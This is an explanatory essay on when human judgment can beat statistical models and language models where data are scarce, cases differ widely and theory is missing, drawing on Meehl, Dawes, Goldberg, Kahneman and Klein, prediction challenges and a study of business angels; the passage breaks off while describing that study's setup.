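# Human judgment against AI where data are scarce and theory is missing

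## What scarce data, varied cases and missing theory do to prediction

Psychologists have compared human judgment with statistical prediction since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing trained professionals' forecasts with those of simple formulas. The formulas generally did better. The tools now include machine-learning models, which are prediction rules that an algorithm fits to past cases, sometimes with thousands of inputs. They also include language models, which are AI systems trained on vast amounts of text that can judge a case from a written description without being fitted to that task.

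People still seem to have an advantage over AI in decisions where there are few comparable precedents, the cases differ widely, and no theory predicts how they will turn out. The argument for this advantage is that algorithms depend on data, while people can reason without much of it. The counterargument is that people also learn from past cases, so they have little to learn from when cases are scarce.

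An investor choosing among new companies faces such a decision. Two hundred founders might ask for money this year when the investor can back ten, and very few of their companies will become large. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025), a public test of how well AI systems pick successful founders, counts a company as a success if it sold or listed its shares at a valuation above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. About 1.9% of young American companies get that far.

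The investor may have forty past investments that are old enough to have a clear result. These data are thin, meaning there are too few past cases with known outcomes to estimate a reliable prediction rule. The cases are also heterogeneous. They include a biotechnology firm, a payments company and a maker of garden furniture, and what held for one is a poor guide to the next. Finally, the investor has no predictive theory, meaning an account of causes that lets you predict the outcome even for a new kind of case. An engineer can calculate what load a new bridge design will bear because mechanics applies to bridges nobody has built yet, but there is no comparable theory for companies.

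Thin data makes a fitted model unstable, since a different forty companies would have produced a different rule. When companies vary widely, a rule that is right on average can still be wrong for the company at hand. Without a theory, nobody can tell which patterns will survive a change of circumstances. Katsikopoulos and Canellas, in *Decoding human behavior with big data?*, retell the case of an image classifier that separated wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, because photographs of wolves tend to have snow in them. It would fail on a wolf standing on grass. The correlation in the photographs was real, but anyone who knows where wolves live can see the mistake. A model of start-up success can go wrong in the same way, for example by favouring founders from one employer because that employer's staff happened to leave during a boom.

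### The arithmetic of a small sample

The damage from thin data has a formula, at least in a simple case. Take a rule that predicts an outcome by multiplying each of k predictors by a weight and adding up the results, where an algorithm has chosen the weights to fit n past cases as closely as possible. Let σ² be the variance of whatever part of the outcome the predictors cannot account for. If we ignore the intercept (the constant term), the expected squared error on a new case is

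σ² × (1 + k / (n − k − 1))

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, prove this for independent, normally distributed predictors, and credit the result to Leo Breiman and David Freedman, who published it in 1983. The 1 in the brackets stands for the error that would remain even with perfect weights. The fraction stands for the error added by estimating the weights from past outcomes. Those outcomes contain noise, which the algorithm fits along with the signal, so each estimated weight is slightly off. Each weight adds, on average, σ²/(n − k − 1) to the error.

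This can be expressed as R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and an R² of 0 means they are no better than guessing the average every time. R² can be negative on out-of-sample cases, meaning cases not used to build the rule.

Suppose ten predictors could account for 20% of the variation if we had the ideal weights, which would be a good result for investment in young companies. If we set the total variance to 1, σ² is 0.80. With the investor's forty cases, the fraction is 10/29, or 0.34, and the expected error is 0.80 × 1.34, or about 1.08. Guessing the average gives an error of 1, so the fitted rule predicts worse than that even though the predictors contain real information. Its out-of-sample R² is about −0.08. With 500 cases, the fraction shrinks to 10/489, the error is about 0.82, and R² reaches 0.18.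 The fitted rule needs 51 cases to match guessing the average.

A rule needs far more cases when the signal is weaker. If the ideal weights could account for only 5% of the variation, the ten-predictor rule would need 201 cases just to predict as well as guessing the average.

Modern machine-learning models often have more adjustable weights than cases, which the formula above does not cover. Belkin and colleagues extend it and find that the error grows without limit as k approaches n, then falls again once k is well past n. This second fall is part of the reason very large models work. But in their model, with predictors chosen at random, a rule with more weights than cases beats guessing the average only if the signal has more variance than the noise, which means a true R² above one half. At a true R² of 0.20, the signal has a quarter of the variance of the noise, so such a rule would not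 beat guessing the average. Statisticians can reduce the error with methods that hold the weights close to zero or to some other starting guess, but those methods work by adding information from outside the forty cases.

Varied cases make the shortage of data worse. Splitting 500 companies evenly among ten industries and fitting a separate rule to each leaves fifty cases per rule, just short of break-even, so an R² of 0.18 drops to roughly zero. Pooling the industries avoids this but gives a rule that misleads in some of them. Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, had the pooling problem with 4,500 of the VCBench founder profiles. One rule picked out founders with a science or engineering background, a degree from a top-ten university and experience of founding a company. It looked promising, with 21.6% of the founders it selected succeeding, but Ihlamur later switched it off because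 it produced many false alarms in biotechnology and in investment firms, where impressive credentials are common among successes and failures alike.

### Why equal weights can win

If estimating weights makes predictions worse, one remedy is to stop estimating them. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for a crude rule, which is to add up the predictors after putting them all on the same scale and reversing any whose higher values point to a worse outcome.

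Equal weights are almost certainly not ideal, but the error they cause is usually small because predictions change little when the weights change. In Dawes's example, X and Y are unrelated predictors, yet the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. Fitted weights avoid this systematic error but are subject to sampling noise, which equal weights are not.

The investor's ten predictors show how the two errors trade off. Suppose five of them really matter twice as much as the other five, and all ten are unrelated to one another. Treating them as equal gives away a tenth of the signal, so the best attainable R² drops from 0.20 to 0.18. In exchange, the algorithm has to estimate a single number, the scale of the total, where before it had ten. These are the expected out-of-sample results:

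| Past cases | R² with ten fitted weights | R² with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | −0.08 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

The fitted weights start to do better at about 370 cases, or 37 per predictor. Dawes's rule of thumb was that they need fifteen or twenty cases per predictor, though he noted that the figure depends on the strength of the signal and how the predictors relate to one another.

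Dawes's real examples show the same pattern. For 861 psychiatric patients with eleven test scores each, a fitted formula for telling psychosis from neurosis correlated at 0.46 with the later diagnosis, while equal weights correlated at 0.34. For 90 psychology students at Illinois with ten measures each, equal weights predicted first-year grades slightly better than fitted weights, 0.60 to 0.57. Equal weights had their clearest advantage with 111 graduate students at Oregon, where a plain sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated at 0.48 with later faculty ratings. Fitted weights reached 0.38, and the admissions committee's own judgments reached 0.19, although Dawes could use only 23 students for the committee comparison.

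Equal weighting still needs a person to choose the predictors and to know whether each one raises or lowers the forecast. Dawes thought people were good at this and bad at combining the predictors afterwards. Choosing predictors and their directions amounts to a rudimentary theory, and for start-ups even that is unreliable. Ihlamur found that the failed founders the model wrongly picked had, on average, more prestigious degrees than the successful founders it rightly picked. An investor who added points for a famous university would have made that error worse.

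### What a rare outcome costs

The formula treats every past case as equally informative, but when the outcome is rare, most cases add very little and the number of successes is what matters. At a base rate (the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs) of 1.9%, collecting 100 successes takes about 5,300 companies. Chen and colleagues estimate that roughly 5,000 American start-ups a year raised more than $100,000 in the 2010s, so 100 successes would require more than a full year's worth of them. The outcomes also take years to appear. The VCBench team followed each company for eight years before recording a failure, because large exits typically take eight to twelve.

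Small samples can leave even simple questions unsettled. Suppose an investor wants to know whether former surgeons make better founders, and finds 100 companies that surgeons started. At a base rate of 2%, about two should succeed. If surgeons were twice as likely to succeed, about four would. But 100 companies with no special advantage will produce four or more successes about one time in seven by luck. An investor who tests twenty such traits should expect two or three to look good even if none of them matters.

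In Ihlamur's experiments, successes were too rare to support complex models. Successes are far more common in the VCBench profiles than in real life, but at 9% they still number only 405 among 4,500 founders. Ihlamur ran more than 120 experiments with several kinds of algorithm, and every kind did best when restricted to rules that test one fact at a time. Splitting founders by earlier exits (a previous company sold or listed) left only about 65 successes on one side, too few to support a further split by education. The most striking pattern, a 60% success rate among founders with two earlier exits, is also the flimsiest, because the published percentages fit a count of five such founders, three of whom succeeded.

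Choosing an easier outcome to predict helps only to a limited extent. *PHBench* (2026) uses a less demanding definition of success, a Series A round, which is usually a company's first large sale of shares to venture investors. Its 67,292 product launches on the website Product Hunt led to 528 such rounds, under 1%. *YC Bench* (2026) avoids the long wait by scoring start-ups on short-term performance within their cohort. This gives more results sooner, but short-term performance is not what investors are ultimately paid for.

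### Scarce cases or unpredictable outcomes?

A forecast can be poor because data are scarce, because the predictors leave out something important, or because the outcome depends heavily on chance. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) separates learning error, which comes from the fitting procedure and shrinks with better data and methods, from irreducible error, which stays the same unless the predictors or the outcome change. More cases reduce the algorithm's learning error. A person could do better than the algorithm if they have information that the predictors leave out, but nobody can predict the part of an outcome that is due to pure chance.

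The Fragile Families Challenge, reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), tested how well rich data can predict life outcomes. It drew on a study that had followed children born in large American cities around 2000. Competitors received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine, and had to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's school grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, a caregiver's layoff and a caregiver's job training. They saw the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers withheld the rest for scoring.

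The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams. The best entries had an R² of about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression on four variables chosen by an expert (the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education, plus an earlier measure of the outcome) was only slightly worse than the winners and beat many of the entries. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. All of them predicted poorly for the same few families, usually those in which something unusual had happened.

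Too little data could still explain the competition's poor predictions, because there were 12,942 variables, about six times the number of families to train on. A follow-up makes that explanation less likely. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used 2,121 of the same families to predict 484 outcomes, trying up to 15,160 models on each. The median R² was 0.03, and the median gain over a model with a single variable was 0.01. Yet some outcomes were quite predictable from the same families, with an R² of 0.62 for height at fifteen and 0.53 for household income. A couple of thousand families were therefore enough when the signal was strong, as it is for things that change slowly or were measured six years earlier.

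The clearest test comes from the Netherlands, where government registers supplied plenty of cases. In *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026), 147 researchers predicted who would have a child within three years. Some used a survey with 987 people whose outcomes were available for training, and others used registers covering the country's six million residents aged 18 to 45. Predictions were judged by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) with recall (the share of actual births that the model predicted). The best register model scored 0.59. It scored 0.50 when trained on only as many people as the survey had, and adding cases beyond about 100,000 people improved it very little. The best survey model scored 0.76. Births were more common in the survey, which inflates that score, but the survey model also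 did better when both models made predictions for the same people. Its advantage came largely from asking people whether they intended to have a child, information that government records do not include.

Sivak and colleagues also estimated how much chance limits prediction by simulating conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure for people whose intentions were fully known. They found that even a model with that information would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register population. The gap between 0.59 and 0.88 is mostly due to missing information or other kinds of chance, and more rows of data would not close it.

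For start-ups nobody can run that simulation, because there is no theory of company growth to base it on. Ihlamur concluded that the limit lay in the career records, which contain nothing about the idea, the market or the team, and found that 84% of the successful founders in the validation sample had no earlier exit and looked just like the failures. The conclusion may be right, but with only 405 successes a subtle pattern could exist and be undetectable, and rival methods scored higher on the same benchmark. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) makes the general point that an outcome is unpredictable only relative to some set of information, and better information may make it predictable. An investor who spends two hours with a founder has soft information, meaning contextual or private knowledge that is not in the recorded data, but may not use it well.

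### How a language model differs

Everything so far concerns models fitted to a table of past cases. Such a model doesn't use the meaning of its column headings, so renaming "earlier exits" to "variable 7" would leave its predictions unchanged. A language model does use the meaning of words. Its training text includes a great deal about founders, industries and failed companies, and it can apply that to a single profile without any past cases. In the terms of the formula, its starting weights come from outside the sample.

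Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, tested five language models on 32 real tables with yes-or-no outcomes. With no examples, the mid-sized models did about as well as a specialised prediction model that had seen sixteen labelled cases, and better than that on tables with free-text columns, such as job descriptions. On artificial tables, whose columns had no real-world meaning, they were only modestly better than guessing on the simplest and close to guessing on the rest. They needed both the real column names and a plain description of the task to use examples efficiently, and having just one could be worse than having neither.

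Sixteen cases is not many, and a fitted model catches up quickly when more cases are easy to get. *Is It Still Worth Training a Classical Model in the Era of LLMs?* (Ding, 2026) compared language models with fitted ones on 18 business tables. In 86% of the comparisons, the fitted model had overtaken the language model by the time it used all the available cases. Where the crossing point fell inside the range tested, the median was about 6% of the training data. Showing the language model five examples helped, but showing it more did little. Ding used two small, cheap models, so stronger ones would probably stay ahead for longer. Collecting a few hundred labelled cases and fitting a model is sound advice for predicting customer churn or house prices, but an investor who wants a few hundred successes at a 1.9% base rate needs more than ten thousand companies.

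Researchers can also combine the two approaches, and the benefit again fades as cases accumulate. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), starting guesses from a language model cut a regression's trimmed error by about 4% at 20 cases and by almost nothing at 50. With far larger samples, how an adapted language model compares with other methods depends on the task. *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) adapted a language model to about 65,000 German life histories to predict the next event in a person's life. The model named the right kind of event 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best of the fitted rival models, and got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%. In the Dutch competition, with four million people to train on, an adapted language model scored 0.57 and ordinary decision-tree methods scored 0.59.

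### The same scarcity for people

Scarce data, varied cases and missing theory make prediction harder for investors as well as algorithms. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reviews decades of research on how people become good at judgment, and concludes that they learn from experience only when feedback is quick and accurate and the task is predictable. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached the same view together. Chess players and firefighters get that kind of feedback, but investors in new companies mostly do not.

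An investor who makes ten investments a year at the base rate will have one big success roughly every five years. An investor three times as good would have about eleven in twenty years, each in a different business, and because outcomes take eight years, many of the later ones would still be undecided at the end. The investor learns nothing from the 190 founders turned away each year unless someone goes back to check on them. An investor can also draw on conversations, other industries or some idea of how companies grow, but a feel for successful founders that comes only from the investor's own record rests on about eleven successes. Ihlamur's algorithms had 405 successes and still could not reliably learn a rule made of two successive questions.

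## When experts beat statistical rules, and when they lose

Many professionals get far more cases to learn from than an investor does, and some of them become very good. Psychologists have studied expert judgment in two traditions, whose researchers long had little sympathy for each other. One is naturalistic decision making, which took shape at a meeting of thirty researchers in 1989. Its researchers interview experienced people about decisions they made at work to find out what they noticed. Researchers in the other tradition, heuristics and biases, compare professional judgments with a formula or a known right answer, and usually find that the professionals do worse.

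Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, leading figures on opposite sides of this debate, spent several years trying to pin down their disagreement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they ended up agreeing on most issues. Klein had started with firefighters and Kahneman with psychologists who assess people, two jobs that differ in how much a person can learn from doing them.

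### Fire commanders and nurses

For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 fire officers, with an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents. The researchers identified 156 moments at which an officer could have acted differently. The officers rarely felt that they had made a choice at all, though the researchers had expected to hear about hard choices. The officers compared two or more options at fewer than 12% of these moments. At more than 80%, they recognised a familiar type of situation and knew the usual response. Most of the decisions took less than a minute.

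Recognition gives the commander one plausible action, which may still be wrong for this building, so the commander imagines carrying it out and looks for the point where it would fail. If it would work, the crew does it. Otherwise the commander adjusts it, and turns to the next most plausible action only if no adjustment fixes the flaw. Chess masters similarly find a promising move quickly and then play it forward in their heads.

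In one incident, an officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed what looked like the heart of the fire at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was getting very hot, yet it was quiet. The officer had no idea what was happening but ordered everyone out. Within a minute the floor collapsed, because the fire was in the basement below. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and his co-authors thought the officer had reacted to the mismatch, since heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together.

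These stories show how commanders think, but they are weak evidence that commanders judge well, because the officers told them from memory and the researchers did not set out to measure whether the decisions were correct. One incident also shows the limits of their skill. A fire at an oil pumping station burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with. They recognised a familiar type of situation at only 10 of the 22 decision points, made many decisions in group discussions that lasted hours, and eventually brought in consultants.

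The best-known success story is about nurses in newborn intensive care units. In a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter, which Kahneman and Klein retell, the nurses could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first they could not explain how. The researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a set of cues, some of which were missing from the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

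Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the same kind of interview to study how nurses recognise a disease that kills part of a premature infant's bowel. Its early signs include a swelling belly, undigested food in the stomach and traces of blood in the stool. Healthy infants are likely to show any one of these during their stay, so a single sign means little. The nurses became worried when two or more appeared together with a sign of infection, such as a change in the infant's colour or activity. Militello interviewed fourteen nurses whose managers had named them as experts and five with one to three years in intensive care, and was surprised to find few differences between the groups. Two years may be enough to learn this skill. Militello did not measure how often the nurses were right, although she asked them for cases in which they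 had been wrong.

Two years is a short time to learn to recognize a rare outcome. The disease affects between 1% and 7.7% of admissions, and the success rate of young American companies falls within that range. But a nurse sees many infants, watches each one closely and learns within days whether the suspicion was correct, while an investor waits eight years to find out and never follows most of the companies.

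Militello's results also resemble a formula. If an infant has one or two early signs, the nurse should watch it more closely. If it has two or more and a sign of infection, the nurse should tell a doctor, and if its abdomen is hard or discoloured, the nurse should do so immediately. Once a researcher has written the cues down, a new nurse or a computer can follow them.

Machines have since found cues that the nurses could not see. *Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* describes a score that a computer calculates from an infant's heartbeat. The heartbeat tends to become less variable, with brief slowdowns, before doctors diagnose sepsis (a severe reaction to infection). In the hours around diagnosis, the average heart rate rose only from 159 to 160 beats a minute, while the score rose visibly. In a randomised trial with 3,003 very small premature infants, showing the score to staff cut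 sepsis-associated mortality from 20% to 12%. The trial compared staff with and without the score, so it did not test whether the score alone would beat a good nurse. *Cardiorespiratory signatures of necrotizing enterocolitis* applies a similar score, built to predict sepsis, to the bowel disease. Among 3,914 infants, the score rose before the clinical diagnosis and ranked a case above a non-case about 76% of the time.

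### Formulas against clinicians

Meehl's 1954 review covered about 20 studies in which a professional, usually a clinical psychologist, and a simple statistical formula predicted the same outcomes, such as success at college, reoffending and violence. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though the clinicians had all the information the formula used and, in several studies, more. Meehl scored one study as a win for the clinicians, but it should have counted as a tie because its statistics were inflated.

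Clinicians may know the right things but apply them unevenly. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), using the 861 psychiatric patients from Dawes's example, each with eleven scores from a personality test. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every patient on a scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted that psychologist's ratings from the eleven scores. He did not use the diagnoses to fit it, so the formula could reflect only how that psychologist tended to weigh the scores.

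Goldberg then compared each psychologist, and the formula that imitated that psychologist, with the actual diagnoses. The formula was more accurate for 25 of the 29 psychologists (86%). The average psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average formula's at 0.31. When Goldberg built the formulas from 86 patients, a tenth of the total, and tested them on the other 775, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of comparisons. In the sample of 200 patients that the psychologists judged most accurately, formulas built from 33 patients were more accurate in 62% of comparisons.

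The mathematics shows where the gain comes from. Goldberg used an equation that splits a judge's accuracy into two parts:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and it was 0.46 here. Rₛ is how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's own ratings, and it averaged 0.77. G is how closely the judge's weighted sum agrees with the best one, and it averaged 0.68. C is the correlation between what the weighted sums leave unexplained in the judge's ratings and what they leave unexplained in the diagnoses. It is positive if the judge sees patterns that a sum cannot express, and it averaged 0.08.

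The first part is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77, or 0.24. The second is about 0.05, and together they roughly match the 0.28 that Goldberg measured. Replacing the judge with the imitating formula raises Rₛ from 0.77 to 1, because a formula always gives the same answer to the same scores. It also removes the second part, which leaves 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Consistency adds about 0.07 and the lost patterns subtract about 0.05, so the formula does slightly better than the judge.

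Boredom, tiredness and distraction make a person rate the same patient differently on different days. This variation has nothing to do with the patient, so it can only lower accuracy. The psychologists may well have read subtle patterns into the scores, but the part of their ratings that their usual weights didn't explain had almost no relation to the diagnosis. If inconsistency is the problem, averaging many judges should also help, because their random errors cancel. Averaging all 29 ratings did help, raising the correlation with the diagnosis to 0.35, and fitting a formula to that average brought no further gain.

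A model that imitates a judge copies the judge's mistakes along with the judge's knowledge. A simple formula that added three of the test scores and subtracted two others, which Goldberg had derived from diagnoses in earlier work, reached 0.44. The psychologists had the same information as the formula, since they saw only the test profiles and never met a patient. The study therefore shows whether psychologists or formulas combine a fixed set of cues better, but not whether a psychologist who met the patient would notice something new.

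Goldberg's method is useful when data are scarce because it needs no outcomes. Using the small-sample formula and the averages in Goldberg's data, a rule fitted to the diagnoses of forty patients, the same number as the investor's past cases with a clear result, would have an out-of-sample R² of about −0.10, which is worse than predicting the average for every patient. A rule fitted to one psychologist's ratings of forty patients would predict that psychologist's new ratings with an R² of about 0.43, because a person's ratings are much more predictable than the illness. An investor who has scored several hundred pitches could build such a rule now, without waiting eight years for outcomes, but it would be useful only if the scores contained some insight.

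Later studies support Meehl. A meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues (2000), which Kahneman and Klein report, covered 136 comparisons of clinical and mechanical prediction, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8. When the two do equally well, the formula is usually cheaper and faster.

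Kahneman and Klein say that such results do not prove people incompetent. Clinicians in Meehl's line of studies never missed a strong cue that the formula picked up. People can find strong cues if they have enough experience and quick feedback. They have more trouble with weak cues, which are hard to spot and easy to apply unevenly, whereas a formula can give a slightly useful cue the same small weight in every case. Most of the tasks in Grove's collection offered only weak cues, so the formulas were often wrong too, though less often than the clinicians. Where the cues are very strong, a formula has a different advantage because people lose concentration. Kahneman and Klein give the example of automatic trains at airports.

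### What each needs in order to work

Kahneman and Klein agree on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning that the available cues have a stable relation to later outcomes. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Both conditions follow from their view that intuition is recognition. A nurse who senses that an infant is ill is matching the infant to patterns in memory, as anyone does who notices that a friend looks tired. If there was no pattern to learn, or no way to learn it, the feeling comes from something other than recognition.

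A high-validity environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players lose many hands, but better play wins more often over time, so there is a skill to learn. Share prices are close to the other extreme, because if public information could reliably predict a rise, investors would already have bought the share and pushed up its price.

The second condition can fail even when the first holds. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment kind when feedback is quick, clear and accurate, and wicked when feedback is misleading. Larrick and Feiler use weather forecasting as an example of a kind environment. A forecaster who says there is a 90% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and repeats this thousands of times. When American forecasters gave that figure, it rained 90% of the time. An example from Hogarth of a wicked environment is that of an early twentieth-century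 physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue and did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his hunches kept coming true.

The feedback investors get can mislead in a similar way. Money, introductions and the reputation of a well-known backer all help a company, so some of an investor's picks may succeed partly because the investor picked them. Larrick and Feiler point out that managers see how the people they hired turned out, but not how the people they rejected would have. A manager whose good hires mostly went to famous universities can't conclude much from that without knowing how candidates from other universities would have done, and may have rejected most of those candidates.

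People can make up for poor personal feedback by learning from others. Medical students learn the results of thousands of studies before they meet patients, so no doctor has to discover the signs of each disease alone. Investors in young companies also have plenty of advice to draw on, but much less of it has been tested that way.

Expertise also tends to cover only part of a job. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and insurance analysts, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges, admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices and poor at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think a financial analyst may judge a firm's commercial prospects well without knowing whether its shares are cheap.

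People often cannot tell whether their own judgments are reliable. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could see who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the predictions were nearly worthless, but he still felt certain. A confident investor with a good record might be skilled or lucky, and the confidence does not show which.

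Naturalistic researchers have long stressed that algorithms have strict requirements of their own. Kahneman and Klein list five. The table applies them to lending to individuals, where algorithms have largely replaced loan officers, and to investing in young companies.

| What an algorithm needs | Personal loans | Young companies |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the list of variables is adequate | Records of income, debts and past repayment | Career records leave out the idea, the market and the team |
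| A reliable, measurable outcome | The borrower repays or does not | A large sale or listing, often eight or more years away |
| A body of similar cases | Very many loans on similar terms | Few successes, in unlike businesses |
| Benefits that justify the cost | One model serves a huge number of decisions | A single investor may make ten investments a year |
| Little risk that changing conditions make it obsolete | Moderate, and lenders can refit the model often | High, and eight-year-old outcomes describe an old market |

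Scarce data and dissimilar cases both undermine the third requirement. Missing theory undermines the first and the last, because nobody can say which quantities decide a company's success or whether the same ones will decide it next year.

Lending also shows that an algorithm can be worth using even when its predictions are weak. Kahneman and Klein class lending as a low-validity task because few borrowers default and those who will are hard to identify. Algorithms took over anyway, and decisions became faster, cheaper and fairer. Lenders had enough cases to make a weak signal useful.

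Failing the five requirements is a reason to doubt an algorithm, but not a reason to trust the person who would decide instead. Intuition that comes only from investing in young companies also does badly on the two conditions for trusting human intuition.

### Broken legs

Meehl described a case in which a person should overrule a formula. The formula, based on age, academic field and so on, gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the person then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Psychologists now use "broken-leg cue" for any rare, decisive fact that is missing from the model.

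Models leave out such facts because they are too rare to learn from. If something happens in one case in a thousand, a collection of 500 past cases has about a 61% chance of containing no example, and no algorithm can estimate a weight without examples. People can make the prediction anyway because they know that someone with a leg in plaster finds it hard to get to a cinema. This knowledge is a small piece of predictive theory that covers a case missing from the data. The officer who ordered the crew out of the burning house did something similar. He did not know about the basement, but he knew enough about fires to see that this one was behaving wrongly.

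An expert's hunch can feel like a broken leg when it isn't one. When an expert and a model disagree on a yes-or-no prediction, exactly one of them is right, so overriding the model improves accuracy only if the expert is right in more than half of the overridden cases. If the model is right 80% of the time and the expert overrides it at random, the expert will be right in only 20% of those cases.

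Most of the evidence suggests that experts override statistical rules too often. In a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Leli and Filskov, a formula using intelligence-test results correctly identified progressive brain damage in 83% of new cases. Experienced clinicians with the same results were right in 58%. When the clinicians also saw the formula's answer, they improved to 75%, still below the 83% they would have reached by accepting it every time.

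*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines American judges who receive an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial and can reject it. When they rejected it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of those did no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm, and they seemed to use relevant private information more often and to react less to dramatic events in a defendant's past.

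The philosophers Bishop and Trout think that experts facing high-stakes judgments should often ignore most of the evidence and follow a simple formula. Kahneman and Klein want people to keep supervising the algorithm, checking its performance and watching for changes in the world that would make it obsolete, though they add that people who supervise machines tend to stop paying attention. The bail results make a blanket rule for or against overrides look wrong. One judge in ten should keep the right to override, but an outsider can identify those judges only from a record of many overrides with known outcomes. A court can compile such a record, but an investor who overrides a model five times a year on companies that take eight years to mature can't do so within a normal career.

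An investor can gain more from a success than they lose on a failure, so someone who backs companies that a model rejected can be wrong nine times in ten and still make money if the tenth company grows large enough. Overriding the model is worthwhile only if those companies return more than the ones the model would have funded with the same money.

### Where people should have an advantage

These findings lead to the fairly definite prediction that weak, noisy cues give people no advantage when data are thin, even if the cues are too weak for a fitted model to exploit. If an investor and a simple rule both use the same application form, the rule should tie or win because it always gives the same form the same score. If a group of investors rate each company separately, their average rating should be more accurate than most members' own ratings, for the same reason that the average of Goldberg's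 29 psychologists was.

People should beat a model when they know something it lacks that strongly predicts the outcome. They may observe it directly, as a nurse sees an infant's colour, or they may have learned it in a field with quicker and clearer feedback than investing. For example, an investor who ran battery factories for fifteen years may hear a founder promise a production yield that no factory achieves. She has seen few successful start-ups, but she has had thousands of days of quick feedback on batteries. If the company's plan depends on that yield, she has found a "broken leg", a fact that justifies overriding the model. Her opinion of the founder's character, formed in the same meeting, isn't backed by comparable experience.

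A comparison between investors and an algorithm means little unless you know what information each had. An investor who wins with extra information may have a real advantage without being especially good at combining evidence, and someone could give the algorithm the same information. Hospitals did something like this for newborns by recording their heartbeats continuously and matching the recordings to later diagnoses. Investors could record their meetings too, but they would wait years for the outcomes and have very few successes to match to the recordings.

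## Business angels against an investment algorithm

Business angels are private individuals who invest their own money in young companies, often adding advice and introductions. *Stats Compendium 2024* (2025), published by the European angel network EBAN, undercounts the market because many investors never report their deals. EBAN had earlier estimated that angels invested €18.5 billion between 2014 and 2016, about two thirds of all early-stage investment in Europe.

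*It's a Peoples Game, Isn't It?!* (Blohm, Antretter and colleagues, 2020) compared the returns of 255 angels with those of a machine-learning algorithm. The algorithm outperformed the average angel, but a group of experienced angels outperformed the algorithm. People often cite this result as evidence that human judgment can still beat an algorithm when data are scarce, but it rests on very few people.

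### How the researchers set up the contest

The angels belonged to one of Europe's largest angel platforms, which the paper does not name. Between December 2013 and June 2018, 623 companies passed the platform's screening and pitched to members, who funded 51 of them. The 255 angels were those who had made at least three investments. Their average stake was about €9,500.

The researchers knew the financial returns of only the 51 funded companies, too few to train on. They trained the algorithm to predict survival instead, because they could check that for all 623 companies. They counted a company as alive if it had a working website with no sign of closure, and used archived copies of dead websites to estimate roughly when the others had closed. They trained the algorithm on the 572 companies that the angels had not funded, 109 of which (about 19%) had closed.

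The algorithm was a set of decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its 42 predictors included the founders' education and careers, starting capital, industry, Google searches for the company's field and the tone of the company's tweets in its first year. The most useful predictor was negative emotion in those tweets, followed by starting capital. Blohm and colleagues fitted the model 2,500 times on random samples of 400 companies and averaged the predictions. Given two companies, at least one of which had failed, the algorithm correctly picked the one that failed sooner about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

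The researchers then ranked the 51 funded companies by predicted risk of failure and built imaginary portfolios from the safest three, the safest four and so on up to fifteen. For comparison, they randomly drew real angels' portfolios of the same sizes.

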